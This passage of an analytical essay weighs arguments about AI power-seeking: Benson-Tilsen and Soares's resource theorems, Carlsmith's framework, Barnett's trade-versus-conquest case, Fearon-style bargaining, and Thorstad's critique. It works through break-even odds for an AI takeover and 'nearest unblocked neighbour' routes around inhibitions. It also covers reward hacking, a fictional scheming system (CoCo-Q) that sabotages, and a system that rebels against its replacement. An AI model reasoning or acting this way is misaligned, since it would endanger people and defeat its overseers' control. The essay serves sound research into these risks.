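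The third theorem covers agents that care about the region, and here the size of the gain does matter. Let u be the best total the agent can achieve elsewhere without the region's resources, and Δu the most that the state of the region could matter to it. Every optimal strategy extracts resources if the agent can use them to achieve a total elsewhere of more than

u + Δu

For example, suppose the agent can score 100 elsewhere without the human region's resources and 103 with them. If the human region can't affect the agent's score by more than 2, the agent will take the resources. If the human region could affect that score by 5, the theorem doesn't determine whether the agent will take them.

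Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits set to 0, 1 or X, where X means disordered. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields a unit of energy. It can spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, though it may value them more in some regions than in others. If it is indifferent to the human region and there are enough 0s elsewhere to turn into 1s, it burns every bit in the human region except perhaps one. If it cares about the human region, it sets bits there to 1 or burns them, leaving at most one 0. Either way, the humans are unlikely to get what they want.

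All this assumes that taking resources is safe and has no lasting downside. Each action has a fixed result, so an attempt never fails unexpectedly. The agent also cares only about the final state of the world, so it has no objection to lying or stealing in themselves. A small change to the Bit Universe can remove the incentive to take resources. If the humans defended their region so well that burning each of their bits took one unit of energy, the agent could do equally well by leaving those bits alone.

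Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent indifferent to a region will strip it of resources "whenever doing so yields net resources". They think Earth meets this condition, since each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds on average around 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter. They argue that a larger supply of energy in space is no reason to leave Earth's alone unless taking it would use more resources than it yields. This is their reply to some critics, who say that a powerful AI system would find so much more energy in space that it would ignore humanity.

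That reply is right in their model, but it no longer holds if the agent could lose what it has elsewhere. Suppose an agent with a linear goal can peacefully collect 100 units of energy in space, and seizing Earth would add one more. If the agent would lose everything by failing, it is choosing between a certain 100 units and a chance of 101, so it should leave Earth alone unless its chance of success is above 100/101, or about 99%. If Earth were its only source of energy, any chance of success would be enough. A plentiful supply elsewhere can therefore protect humanity, but only while humanity or its allies can threaten that supply.

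They don't claim that powerful agents will always use force. In their model, an agent trades as long as it gains more that way than by taking resources by force or other means. They think it's reasonable to expect trade only from a machine that isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

### When takeover is harder

The classic argument assumes that a takeover is very likely to succeed and that there are many ways to do it. Carlsmith explains that a high chance of success makes the drawbacks of failure irrelevant, while a variety of routes prevents inhibitions from blocking the agent. He expects the two conditions to occur together in most cases, since a plan that is very likely to work can probably survive many different obstacles. But a system could have only one route that was almost sure to work, or a hundred that would probably fail.

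| | Many routes to power | Few routes to power |
|---|---|---|
| **Success almost certain** | Only whether the agent prefers success to the best benign alternative matters | The agent's inhibitions about those routes also matter |
| **Success uncertain** | The size of the gain, the chance of success and the result of failure all matter | All five factors matter |

In the top left cell, nearly any goal leads to takeover. In the other three, knowing that power would be useful isn't enough to conclude that a system would attempt one. Carlsmith complains that arguments for AI risk tend to move quickly from general properties, such as being goal-directed, to the assumption that a rational system would of course try to take over. He says his own 2021 report on power-seeking also somewhat neglects the details.

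In a reply to comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he goes further and says there is no "very clean argument" for expecting dangerous power-seeking from systems unless they can take over very easily and in many ways. He sees instead a set of difficulties that become more worrying as takeover becomes easier. This concession is significant, but it doesn't show that systems with fewer or harder routes to takeover are safe. The agent in the earlier table with a B of 0.1 and no inhibitions would attempt a takeover even if it expected to fail eight times out of nine.

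### Ways round an inhibition

Even if developers manage to give a capable system a strong aversion to lying, it might find a way to deceive people that doesn't meet its internal definition of a lie. Similarly, a system with an aversion to killing might still design another system to do the killing. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem, because the system turns to the permitted plan closest to the forbidden one.

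Gaps in a system's inhibitions matter much more when it has many routes to takeover. Suppose the inhibitions have a 90% chance of forbidding each route, independently of the others. They then have a 59% chance of forbidding all of five routes, but only a 0.003% chance of forbidding all of 100. If the chance for each route rises to 99%, these figures become 95% and 37%. Developers would need almost perfect inhibitions to contain a system with hundreds of routes, while fairly crude ones might contain a system with a handful.

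The assumption of independence is too pessimistic if a few broad rules cover most of the routes. Carlsmith suggests rules such as not lying, not manipulating people, not hacking anything and not doing anything that humans wouldn't approve of at the time. He thinks that if developers had good control over a system's inhibitions, such rules might block most ways of taking over, and the problem of unblocked neighbours might not be so hard in practice. For weaker systems, punishing obvious kinds of bad behaviour in training might even be enough.

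This depends on the system caring about the rules as its developers understand them. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposes telling an AI system to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or otherwise disturbing the world. The commenter argues that if the system couldn't understand the second part of the instruction, there would be no reason to think it could understand the first. The summary anticipates the reply that a sufficiently intelligent system will know what people meant but will act on the goal it actually has. The system could therefore understand a prohibition without being inhibited by it.

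Inhibitions that are too broad also make a system less useful. Carlsmith notes that an AI system running a company can't be averse to all forms of power-seeking, because companies legitimately compete for customers, money and influence. Its inhibitions have to apply only to the kinds of power its developers don't intend it to seek.

If the incentive is weak, an inhibition can prevent a takeover attempt without blocking every plan. Suppose a system has one takeover plan that is 99% likely to work but involves lying, which lowers the value of success from 1 to 0.94, and another that involves no lying but is only 90% likely to work. Failure is again worth 0. The first plan is worth 0.99 × 0.94, or about 0.93, and the second is worth 0.9. A system whose best benign alternative is worth 0.95 will reject both, even though the second is an unblocked neighbour of the first. A system whose alternative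 is worth 0.1 will accept either, and will prefer the one that involves lying. It gains enough from takeover to go ahead despite the inhibition, so it doesn't need to find a way round it.

### Growing capability

A natural reply is that a limited chance of success protects people only temporarily. AI systems are becoming more capable, so their chances of taking over should approach 100% unless people's defences improve as quickly. Some systems will eventually be in the position that the classic argument describes, and people should worry about those systems.

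To see how the strength of the incentive matters as systems improve, suppose that developers release one new system a year, and that each can attempt a takeover only in the year of its release. The first has a 10% chance of success, and the chance of failure halves each year. If every system has a B of 0.1 and no inhibitions, the first just breaks even by trying, and the second, with a 55% chance of success, makes the attempt. If every system has a B of 0.95 instead, none tries until the sixth, whose chance of failure is about 2.8%. An inhibition of 0.04 delays the first attempt until the eighth system, and an inhibition of 0.06 prevents any attempt, as long as no system can find an equally promising route that avoids the inhibition.

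A delay of several years is valuable if people use it well. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that weaker systems could help with alignment research (on giving AI systems the goals people want them to have), controlling other AI systems and computer security, and perhaps help people coordinate. Developers would then be better prepared for systems that can take over easily. The weaker systems' incentives also matter here, because a system that wants power could sabotage research meant to prevent its successors from taking over.

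Carlsmith also doubts that the first superintelligent system will necessarily have a decisive strategic advantage, although he finds it disturbingly plausible if progress is very fast. Many slightly weaker systems would already exist by then. Some would have spent a long time strengthening defences against the first superintelligence, and rival developers would probably have systems not far behind. But his best guess is that even the most basic superintelligence would easily get through the best security measures available in early 2025, when he was writing.

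Relying on AI systems to restrain one another could fail if they join forces, or if each stops obeying people at about the same time without any agreement. Carlsmith points out that these scenarios require more explanation than a takeover by a single system. The systems that matter must all have goals that lead them to rebel, and if they cooperate, they must also be able to reach an agreement and prefer it to continuing to work with people. Copies of the same model are likely to have similar goals, which makes cooperation easier, but a copy could also want power only for itself. Even so, he thinks it will be much harder to avoid depending on the good behaviour of AI systems as a group than on that of any one system.

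Another commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* accepts that weaker systems will face a real trade-off but expects them to favour seeking power. The commenter guesses that they would value the best benign alternative, B, at "very close to zero", because their goals would have almost nothing in common with ours and people couldn't credibly promise them a share of the future. If B is 0.01 and failure is worth 0, a 2% chance of success is enough to justify an attempt. The systems might also use a peaceful period to prepare, through actions that look harmless but gradually improve their odds. Matthew Barnett, a critic of the classic argument, replies in the same discussion that even an agent with quite different values could do well by lawful work and trade. If he is right, B could be high for many goals unrelated to human welfare.

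## Peaceful gain as the rival to seizure

In a July 2024 comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Barnett argued that a system whose goal is paperclips could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and spend the proceeds on a "gargantuan" number of paperclips. It wouldn't have to share anyone's values or hurt anyone.

Barnett compares peaceful gain with a violent takeover. In a takeover, the attacker has to spend resources on a war, and everyone whose plans it would upset has a reason to fight back, including AI systems that care no more about people than the attacker does. Somebody may discover the plot early, perhaps while the attacker is recruiting allies, or the attacker may lose and be shut down or heavily penalised. An agent with some aversion to risk should therefore usually prefer trade and diplomacy. Barnett also doubts that AI systems will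 unite against people. If a war for control of the world breaks out, he thinks each side will probably include both humans and AI systems.

The argument doesn't assume that AI systems will be weak, stupid or bad at coordinating. In terms of the break-even chance, Barnett thinks B, which Carlsmith calls "non-takeover satisfaction", is high for many goals, and that the losses and risks of war lower S, q and F.

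Barnett adds that if the opposing view were right, and powerful agents had a standing reason to conquer anyone with different values, history should contain far more attempts at conquest than it does. He fully shares the values of almost no one else on Earth, yet the rest of the world has not violently disempowered him. This is good evidence that a difference in values is not enough to start a war. It is weaker evidence about agents that could win one easily, since no person or country has ever been able to defeat everyone else easily.

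### A gargantuan number, or 10^55

*Instrumental convergence* compares conquest with peaceful trade in a way that favours conquest. Suppose a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could make 10^55 paperclips by spreading as far as possible and converting all the matter it reached. Anyone who predicts that it will instead trade with people and respect their property has to explain how it could make at least as many paperclips that way. Otherwise, respecting property rights isn't its best strategy, even if it is much better than doing nothing.

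A companion article, Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way*, warns that people looking for reasons why such an agent would be nice tend to stop at the first nice policy that yields some paperclips, whereas the agent keeps looking for one that yields more. One popular reason is comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. This principle compares trade with no trade, but not with theft. Suppose the people living on a piece of land make 5 tonnes of paperclips a year for the agent, in exchange for goods worth 2 tonnes to it, so that it gains 3 tonnes from the trade. If machines on the same land could make 50 tonnes a year, the agent would gain far more by getting rid of the people.

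That is a sound reply to anyone who relies on comparative advantage alone. However, both articles compare strategies that succeed, and the figure of 10^55 is for an agent that is "initially unopposed". Barnett's argument depends on the resistance and risk of failure that this condition removes.

Suppose the agent does face opposition and gets nothing if it fails. If its goal is linear, its break-even chance of success is the number of paperclips it could make lawfully divided by the number it could make by conquest. If property rights left it a ten-millionth of the matter within reach, it could lawfully make 10^48 paperclips, but it would still attempt a takeover with any chance of success above one in ten million. If it could lawfully claim half of that matter, it would need a chance above 50%. For a goal that saturates at a billion paperclips, both lawful outcomes are practically as good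 as conquest, so a slight risk of failure would deter the agent. Barnett's argument is therefore strong for saturating goals, but for linear ones it depends on how much of the universe the law would let an AI system own.

### The Neanderthals

Erich Grunewald replied to Barnett that the same considerations applied to *Homo sapiens* and the Neanderthals. Violence was costly for humans, the Neanderthals had a strong motive to fight back, and trade might have avoided the risks. No single human was in charge, and humans probably often fought one another. The Neanderthals still died out, and Grunewald thinks this was largely because of what humans did. He points out that an AI takeover also need not be a single violent event. AI systems could compete with people for land and energy, and their population could grow much faster. He doesn't think the analogy is perfect or conclusive.

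Barnett accepts that a more intelligent population sometimes displaces a less intelligent one, although he thinks the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent is rather weak. He rejects the stronger claim that a more intelligent population will, by default, develop instrumental goals that lead to the other's extinction unless the two share values. One extinction can't establish that claim. But Barnett's argument concerns a decision to go to war, which leaves a gap, because the Neanderthals may have disappeared without one, through many small encroachments that each took little effort and carried hardly any risk.

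### Why war is wasteful

A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* attributes to many social scientists the view that war is usually costlier and riskier than trade, provided that the parties are rational, have adequate information and can negotiate. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) examines what happens when such conditions fail. He starts from the puzzle that wars are costly and yet keep happening. Whatever settlement a war produces, both sides would have done better to agree to it beforehand and save the cost of fighting, even if each expected to gain more from the war than it spent. An explanation of war between rational states therefore has to identify what stopped them from making a bargain, not only why fighting looked attractive.

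Suppose an AI side and a human side are in dispute over a prize worth 1, the AI side would win a war with a probability of 0.7, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. Fighting is then worth

AI side: 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6

human side: 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2

Any split that gives the AI side between 0.6 and 0.8 is better for both sides than fighting. More generally, if the AI side would win with probability p, and the harm from war is a for the AI side and h for people, the acceptable splits give the AI side between p − a and p + h, within the limits of 0 and 1. As long as war harms at least one side, some split is better for both than fighting. The calculation assumes that both sides value the prize linearly and agree about the odds.

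| Chance that the AI side wins | Least the AI side will accept | Most that people can keep | Least that people will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 70% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 95% | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 |

The model shows that an acceptable split exists, but not that the current arrangement is one. If AI systems can't own anything, an AI side with a 70% chance of winning fights, because fighting is worth 0.6 to it and peace is worth nothing. Barnett's paperclip maker starts by campaigning for property rights because its peaceful route to wealth depends on them. The value of B therefore depends on both the system's goal and what people are willing to offer.

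### Why the two sides may fight anyway

One reason that rational parties fail to reach a bargain is that each knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and may gain by misrepresenting them. Suppose people can't tell whether an AI system would win a war 30% or 70% of the time. With the same costs as before, a weak system would accept 0.2 and a strong one would hold out for 0.6. If people offer 0.6, either kind accepts and people keep 0.4. If they offer 0.2, they keep 0.8 when the system is weak, but a strong system fights, which leaves people with 0.2 on average. If there is a one in three chance that the system is strong, the low offer is worth

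2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6

People then do better by making the low offer and accepting a one in three chance of war. Asking the system how strong it is doesn't solve the problem, because a weak system would claim to be strong to get the higher offer. A strong system might struggle to prove its strength, because once it shows how it would win, people can block that route.

Some prizes may also be hard to divide. Fearon's example is which prince should sit on the Spanish throne. He finds indivisibility a less convincing explanation for war, because the parties can usually compensate each other, take turns or leave the decision to chance. If the prize in the first example were indivisible, the two sides could hold a lottery that the AI side had a 70% chance of winning. This would be worth 0.7 to the AI side and 0.3 to people, in each case 0.1 more than war. But the loser would get nothing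 and could still go to war, so the lottery works only if both sides will respect the result. Powell (2006) concludes that commitment problems are the real cause of wars over indivisible prizes.

A commitment problem arises when both sides would prefer a bargain to war, but at least one of them would later have a reason to break it. Such problems are especially serious when the balance of power is shifting. Suppose the AI side has a 30% chance of winning a war this year and a 90% chance from next year on, and this year accounts for a tenth of everything at stake. War now is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to people. If they wait, the AI side will be able to insist on at least 0.8 of what is left. Even if it lets them have everything this year, people can expect at most

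0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

They do better to attack now. The AI side would promise them a permanent share of 70%, which would leave both sides better off than an immediate war, but next year it would have no reason to keep the promise. Fearon argues that wars in which a declining power attacks a rising one result from the inability to make commitments rather than from the shift in power itself.

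The AI can be the side that is losing power. If a system has a 30% chance of winning now and expects its developers to replace it next year, rebellion is worth 0.2 to it. People could promise it 0.3 for staying peaceful, but once they had replaced it they could break the promise and it couldn't stop them. This is one way to make sense of the commenter's guess that weaker AI systems would value the best benign alternative at "very close to zero", since a system that doesn't believe any promise can count only on what people give it in advance.

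Organised violence is dangerous within a well-ordered state because the central government may punish it, but Fearon notes that no such authority exists between states. Barnett's paperclip maker works and trades under the protection of law, so his argument holds only if someone can still enforce the law when AI systems are much more capable than people. His best answer to this problem is that many of those systems would have their own reasons to resist a violent takeover.

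### Making cooperation pay

Shulman (2010) made the same comparison earlier, in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. He considers AI systems that could plausibly threaten humanity but couldn't be confident of winning. He argues that such systems are less dangerous than the analysis of very powerful ones suggests, because a lower chance of success also weakens the motive to attack. Whether they attack depends mainly on how the expected utility of cooperation compares with that of successful and failed aggression.

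Suppose ten systems, each in a separate world, have break-even chances of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. If success is certain, all ten attack and win. If each has a 50% chance of success, only the first five attack, and on average two and a half of them win. Halving the chance of success thus halves both the number of attacks and the share that succeed, which cuts takeovers by three quarters.

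Shulman suggests that if people can't make AI systems robustly safe, they could still reduce the risk by building systems whose demands take little to satisfy, or by credibly committing to arrangements that make successful aggression less attractive relative to cooperation.

Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, propose a legal arrangement of the latter kind in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that humans and misaligned AI systems will by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked. The following table illustrates this with invented payoffs, with the AI side's first in each cell.

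| | People stay peaceful | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI side stays peaceful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **AI side attacks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If people stay peaceful, the AI side gets 5 by attacking and 3 otherwise. If people attack, it gets 1 by fighting back and 0 otherwise. People face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1 each.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They argue that protection from cruelty alone would do little, while economic rights would let humans and AI systems make many small trades over a long period, each giving both sides a reason to keep the peace. Suppose these trades raise each side's payoff from 3 to 6 if both stay peaceful. Neither side then gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects an attack still does better to attack, so in this example the rights make peace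 possible without guaranteeing it.

The trades must also be worth more than 2 to each side, or the original dilemma returns. *AGI and war* gives a reason to doubt that they always will be (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can). Most of the value of production now goes to people rather than to natural resources or machines, so an invader who kills the inhabitants destroys the most valuable thing in the country. Enslaving them also takes a lot of effort, because people are hard to control. If AI systems could do the work instead, a conqueror would lose much less by killing people, and people would have less to offer in trade, so any peace that depended on their labour would become less secure.

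### Deals with AI systems

Developers could try to make deals with AI systems before those systems have any legal rights. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* discusses systems that secretly pursue their own goals but are too weak to take over. Its fictional example, set in March 2028, is CoCo-Q, an AI system that would love to dominate the future but knows it has no reasonable chance of overpowering even the company that runs it. CoCo-Q usually does as it is told but occasionally commits subtle sabotage. Since it expects so little from rebellion, a modest payment could be enough to win its cooperation, if it believed that the company would pay.

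CoCo-Q might still refuse if it expected a more powerful successor with the same goals to take over. Suppose it has a 1% chance of taking over by itself but thinks such a successor has a 40% chance. If revealing its goals would ruin the successor's chances, the deal must be worth more to CoCo-Q than a 40% chance of takeover, rather than a 1% chance. Redwood Research expects many misaligned systems to care mainly about themselves, or to be unsure what they would value after reflection and therefore less sure that other systems would share their goals. A reader objected that being unsure of one's own values is no reason to be less sure that others share them. This seems right for copies of a single model, which might be equally unsure of their values and still expect to agree.

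Paying AI systems could also reward the wrong ones. In a discussion of *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Stephen Fowler worried that the models that convince people they are owed something may be the ones best at manipulation. This objection is stronger against payments based on a system's pleas than against payments for work that people can check.

Deals also require AI systems to keep their side of the bargain. *Honorable AI* points out that keeping a commitment takes skill as well as character. A system might sincerely promise to share power and then fail to build a successor that honours the promise. A dishonest system would make the same promise, so people would need some way to tell the two apart before relying on either.

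Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares some agreements to insurance, which has to be bought before the loss occurs. While the United States and China don't know which of them might gain a decisive strategic advantage, both should prefer a commitment to share some of the resulting power or resources over an outright gamble. After one of them has won, it has little to gain from sharing.

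An early agreement benefits both sides most if their goals saturate, because a guaranteed half of the world's resources is then almost as good as all of them. If both goals are linear, the agreement's only advantage is that it avoids the losses from a conflict. In either case, the agreement works only if the eventual winner cannot back out.

### Losing control without a fight

Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant in the discussion of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, observed that Barnett's argument is little comfort to people who worry about AI systems taking over by any means, violent or not. A system that does very well by lawful means has a high B and little reason to seize power, but it and others like it may end up with almost everything anyway. Similarly, in the bargaining model, people can keep at most 0.15 of the prize by peaceful agreement when the AI side has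 a 95% chance of winning a war.

Cotton-Barratt imagines AI systems that gain control lawfully and then decide that people use too many resources. The systems use legitimate means to reduce people's rights and later to cull the population, until a small number of people live in something like a nature reserve.

Barnett thinks a peaceful transfer of power to AI systems would be much better than a violent one and not very bad in itself, although he concedes that a future run by AI systems could be practically worthless if none of them were conscious. He imagines silicon robots that behave exactly as humans do and feel happiness and pain in the same way. If they lawfully came to own most of the world's wealth, he sees no more reason to object than if a group of humans had done so. He argues that anyone who fears a peaceful takeover by other kinds of AI should be able to point to a morally relevant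 difference between them and these robots.

Cotton-Barratt agreed that such robots, and various other AI systems, should be free to grow rich lawfully. He was concerned about the responsibilities of the people who create them. He said that if an oracle announced that the babies in a certain crèche would be extremely influential, it would be appropriate to take more care than usual in raising them.

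## How published risk arguments get from "useful" to "pursued"

Barnett and his critics disagree about whether an AI system would do better by trade or by conquest, but both sides accept that the answer depends on comparing the two. The best-known statements of instrumental convergence omit this comparison. Within a sentence or two, they usually go from claiming that power is useful for most goals to claiming that AI systems will pursue it.

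### "Implying" and "because"

Bostrom's 2012 thesis is that attaining certain things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many different final goals and circumstances, "implying" that these things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The word "implying" joins a claim about usefulness to a prediction about what agents will pursue.

The claim about usefulness is about how many goals power would help achieve, regardless of how much it would help, so raising an agent's chance of success from 99.9% to 100% counts as much as raising it from 10% to 90%. The claim is also about having power rather than trying to get it. Fluent Mandarin would help people achieve many different goals, but most of the people it would help never learn it because they would rather spend the thousands of hours on something else. Whether an agent pursues something depends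 on the time and resources it would take, how likely the attempt is to fail, and what else the agent could be doing.

Bostrom is more careful at the end of his paper. He considers an agent that wants only to calculate the digits of π, and warns that it would destroy people if it expected to calculate more digits that way than by continuing to cooperate. This is the right comparison, and because it uses the agent's expectations, it accounts for the chance that the attempt would fail. But Bostrom doesn't estimate how often the condition would hold.

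Later authors have handled this step in different ways. Thorstad quotes a 2024 survey by the philosophers Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who define instrumental convergence as the claim that certain subgoals, such as gathering resources and resisting shutdown, are useful for a wide variety of final goals. This definition doesn't cover how much those goals gain or whether a system would pursue the subgoals, so predicting behaviour from it requires another premise. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) starts from the broader claim that such subgoals are useful for almost any final goal, and infers directly that even a system with the simple goal of fetching coffee "would pursue survival". As the coffee robot example showed, how far it would go to survive depends on how likely an interruption is and what it would risk by preventing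 one.

The philosopher Leonard Dung makes the boldest inference. In the abstract of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he writes that because disempowering humanity is useful for a large range of misaligned goals, misaligned AI "will try to disempower humanity". Dung writes "will" where Bostrom wrote "likely", and he says AI will pursue power over everyone rather than just power in general. The only support he offers in that sentence is again prevalence, the claim that many goals would benefit.

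### Carlsmith's report

Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes a more careful argument. It concerns systems with advanced capabilities that make plans and understand how power would help them. Carlsmith calls a system's behaviour misaligned if its designers didn't intend it and it results from a problem with the system's objectives. Such behaviour needn't involve seeking power. He imagines an AI system that is supposed to supply two towns from an electrical grid but, in certain storms, sends electricity to only one. This could do a lot of harm, but the system would be much more dangerous if it also hacked into other computers to improve its calculations or resisted attempts to take control of the grid away from it.

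In his version of instrumental convergence, we should expect a system that plans in pursuit of problematic objectives to also seek power in unintended ways, "in general and by default". He argues that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition", so such a system will generally have incentives, "other things equal", to gain and keep it.

If a system has an incentive to seek power, other things equal, it would gain something by doing so, but we don't know how much. Other things are equal only if seeking power takes no time or resources, can't fail and involves nothing the system dislikes. Carlsmith illustrates how much this matters in discussing the objection that people don't seem especially hungry for power. Most people don't try to start a billion-dollar company, because the returns to the effort are too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion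 dollars. Suppose a would-be founder has a one in 10,000 chance of making the billion and would give up $500,000 in wages. The expected winnings are only $100,000, so founding the company is a bad bet even for someone who values every dollar equally. Crossing the street takes a minute, so almost anyone would do it.

Carlsmith also infers less from convergence than it may seem. He calls a system fully aligned with respect to power only if it would never seek power in unintended ways, whatever physically possible input it received. The hypothesis predicts only that a misaligned system will fall short of this standard, so it would seek power in at least one possible situation. A person who would never found a company but would take the cheque falls short in the same way. A system could fall short and still behave well in every situation it actually meets, which Carlsmith calls practical alignment.

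By 2024 Carlsmith saw this as a weak point in his report. In a footnote to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he calls the report "somewhat guilty" of neglecting the trade-offs that weaker systems would face. In the comments, he explains that the report argues from misaligned behaviour on some inputs to power-seeking on some inputs. He adds that predicting power-seeking on the inputs a system will actually receive also requires assessing how hard it is to control the system's objectives, capabilities and circumstances. He describes the report's attempt at that assessment as "more of a catalog of challenges than a direct argument".

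Carlsmith was replying to a commenter who had accused the report of leaving out the costs and benefits of a takeover. He pointed to passages about arranging a system's circumstances so that seeking power would be a bad bet, and the commenter withdrew the accusation and apologised. The report does discuss costs, but its statement of instrumental convergence doesn't include them.

### Thorstad's three claims

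Thorstad separates the claims that Bostrom's "implying" joins together, and adds a stronger one:

1. Goal Realization: several things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several such things.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

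Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, while many authors define convergence as Goal Realization. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* quotes an earlier piece by Thorstad, which called a version of Goal Realization "nearly trivial" because humans, toddlers and toads would all be better able to achieve their goals with more power.

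Thorstad would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, which illustrates the gap between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. The robbery can't fail, so the risk of prison doesn't explain his refusal, and the sum may be very large. In the inequality for a takeover attempt, q is 1 and S may be far above B, but his scruples make the inhibition I larger than S − B.

The same commenter quotes an example from Gallow in which someone doesn't pursue a useful thing for a different reason. Being a billionaire might help Gallow pursue his ends. But even if he has no objection to great wealth, he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to secure it, and he might not succeed.

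Growing capability affects these obstacles differently. If an agent holds back because the gain is too small, an easier or safer route to power can change its mind, as the cheque across the street does. If it objects to the act itself, making the act easier doesn't help, which is why Thorstad can stipulate that he would get away with the robbery. Scruples could therefore protect people even from systems much more capable than humans, as long as those systems object to every route to power they find. People have much less protection if such systems hold back only because the gain is small.

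A defender of Goal Pursuit could reply that an agent's utility function is supposed to include everything it cares about. If Thorstad's utility function gives enough weight to fairness, the robbery doesn't serve his goals at all, and the example is no longer a case of an agent refusing something useful. This reply closes the gap but makes Goal Realization much harder to establish. A defender would have to show that extra money or computing power is worth having given everything the agent values, not just that it would advance one of the agent's goals.

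The step from Goal Pursuit to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit concerns how much power agents want. Thorstad wants his monthly salary, so he pursues money, but few people pursue it at great expense to others, and almost nobody seeks control of the world. He says this is partly because they don't expect to succeed and partly because most people find the prospect unappealing. Both earlier obstacles apply here. If a goal is half achieved with a thousandth of the world's resources, an agent has a strong reason to get that first thousandth and very little reason to seize the rest. An agent might also want much more but refuse to take it from others.

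Thorstad asks for too much when he says defenders must show AI systems to be "so utterly unconcerned with the consequences" that they would accept humanity's disempowerment in exchange for power. An agent can be quite concerned about the consequences and still seek power if it gains enough by it. For example, the dissatisfied agent in the earlier table had an inhibition of 0.5 but a break-even chance of only 20%.

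### How misaligned would a system have to be?

Thorstad considers two defences of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. One is an informal argument that humanity will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned systems, and that misaligned systems would probably seek power to a catastrophic degree. He objects that the argument works only if "misaligned" means different things in the two claims. Small errors in a system's goals, such as slightly overvaluing green tea, are almost inevitable, but they give it no reason to disempower anyone. If "misaligned" instead means having errors large enough to give it such a reason, defenders need to argue that people will deploy systems with errors that large.

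He describes two errors of the required size. In catastrophic underweighting, a system gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In rapid swamping, it values some achievable goal so highly that the goal outweighs this harm. Suppose a takeover would add 1 to what the system achieves, while the harm to humanity, correctly valued, counts for −1,000. An error of 10% in either number wouldn't change the system's choice. It would have to shrink the harm or inflate the achievement by a factor of more than 1,000 to prefer even a takeover that was certain to succeed.

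Errors of this size still don't make a takeover worth much risk. Suppose the system counts the harm as only 0.5, its best benign alternative is worth 20 and a failed attempt is worth 0. Success is then worth 20 + 1 − 0.5 = 20.5, so the chance of success must be at least 20/20.5, or about 98%, for the attempt to break even. A system can therefore be misaligned in Thorstad's strong sense and still have too little to gain. Thorstad objects that defenders haven't shown that AI systems will lack the values that would restrain them. Defenders would also have to show that a takeover would serve the systems' other goals well enough to justify the risk.

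There are several reasons to fear large errors. Designers often reward a proxy for what they want, and a capable system may find ways to satisfy the proxy that nobody intended. Russell imagines a superintelligent system, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, that gives every living person tumours so that it can test more drugs. In a simpler, real case, an agent rewarded when few tomatoes looked dry put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the tomatoes. Goals can also carry over badly to new settings. An agent that learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests once keys were plentiful. Finally, a system that wanted to disempower people would have a reason to hide that goal.

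Thorstad accepts that such errors will occur and some will escape detection. He replies that many of the examples involve very simple systems, that none comes close to the degree of error the argument requires, and that language models understand instructions and morality much better. He asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was superintelligent and aimed only to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

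The answer is good evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but much weaker evidence about how a system would act if it could carry the plan out. Carlsmith had already argued in his report that a system will probably learn what people want as it becomes more capable, and that the hard part is getting it to pursue this for its own sake. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives a reason training may not achieve this. Seeking power often leads to results that people reward, so trainers who punish it whenever they notice it may end up rewarding systems that do it discreetly. These points show that Thorstad's case for expecting small errors needs evidence about how systems act as well as what they say, though they don't show that large errors are likely.

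### What the theorems leave out

The other defence of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit relies on results about most goals. Thorstad focuses on the results of Turner and colleagues, according to which most permutations of a reward function favour avoiding shutdown. He raises two objections besides the Dreamland case.

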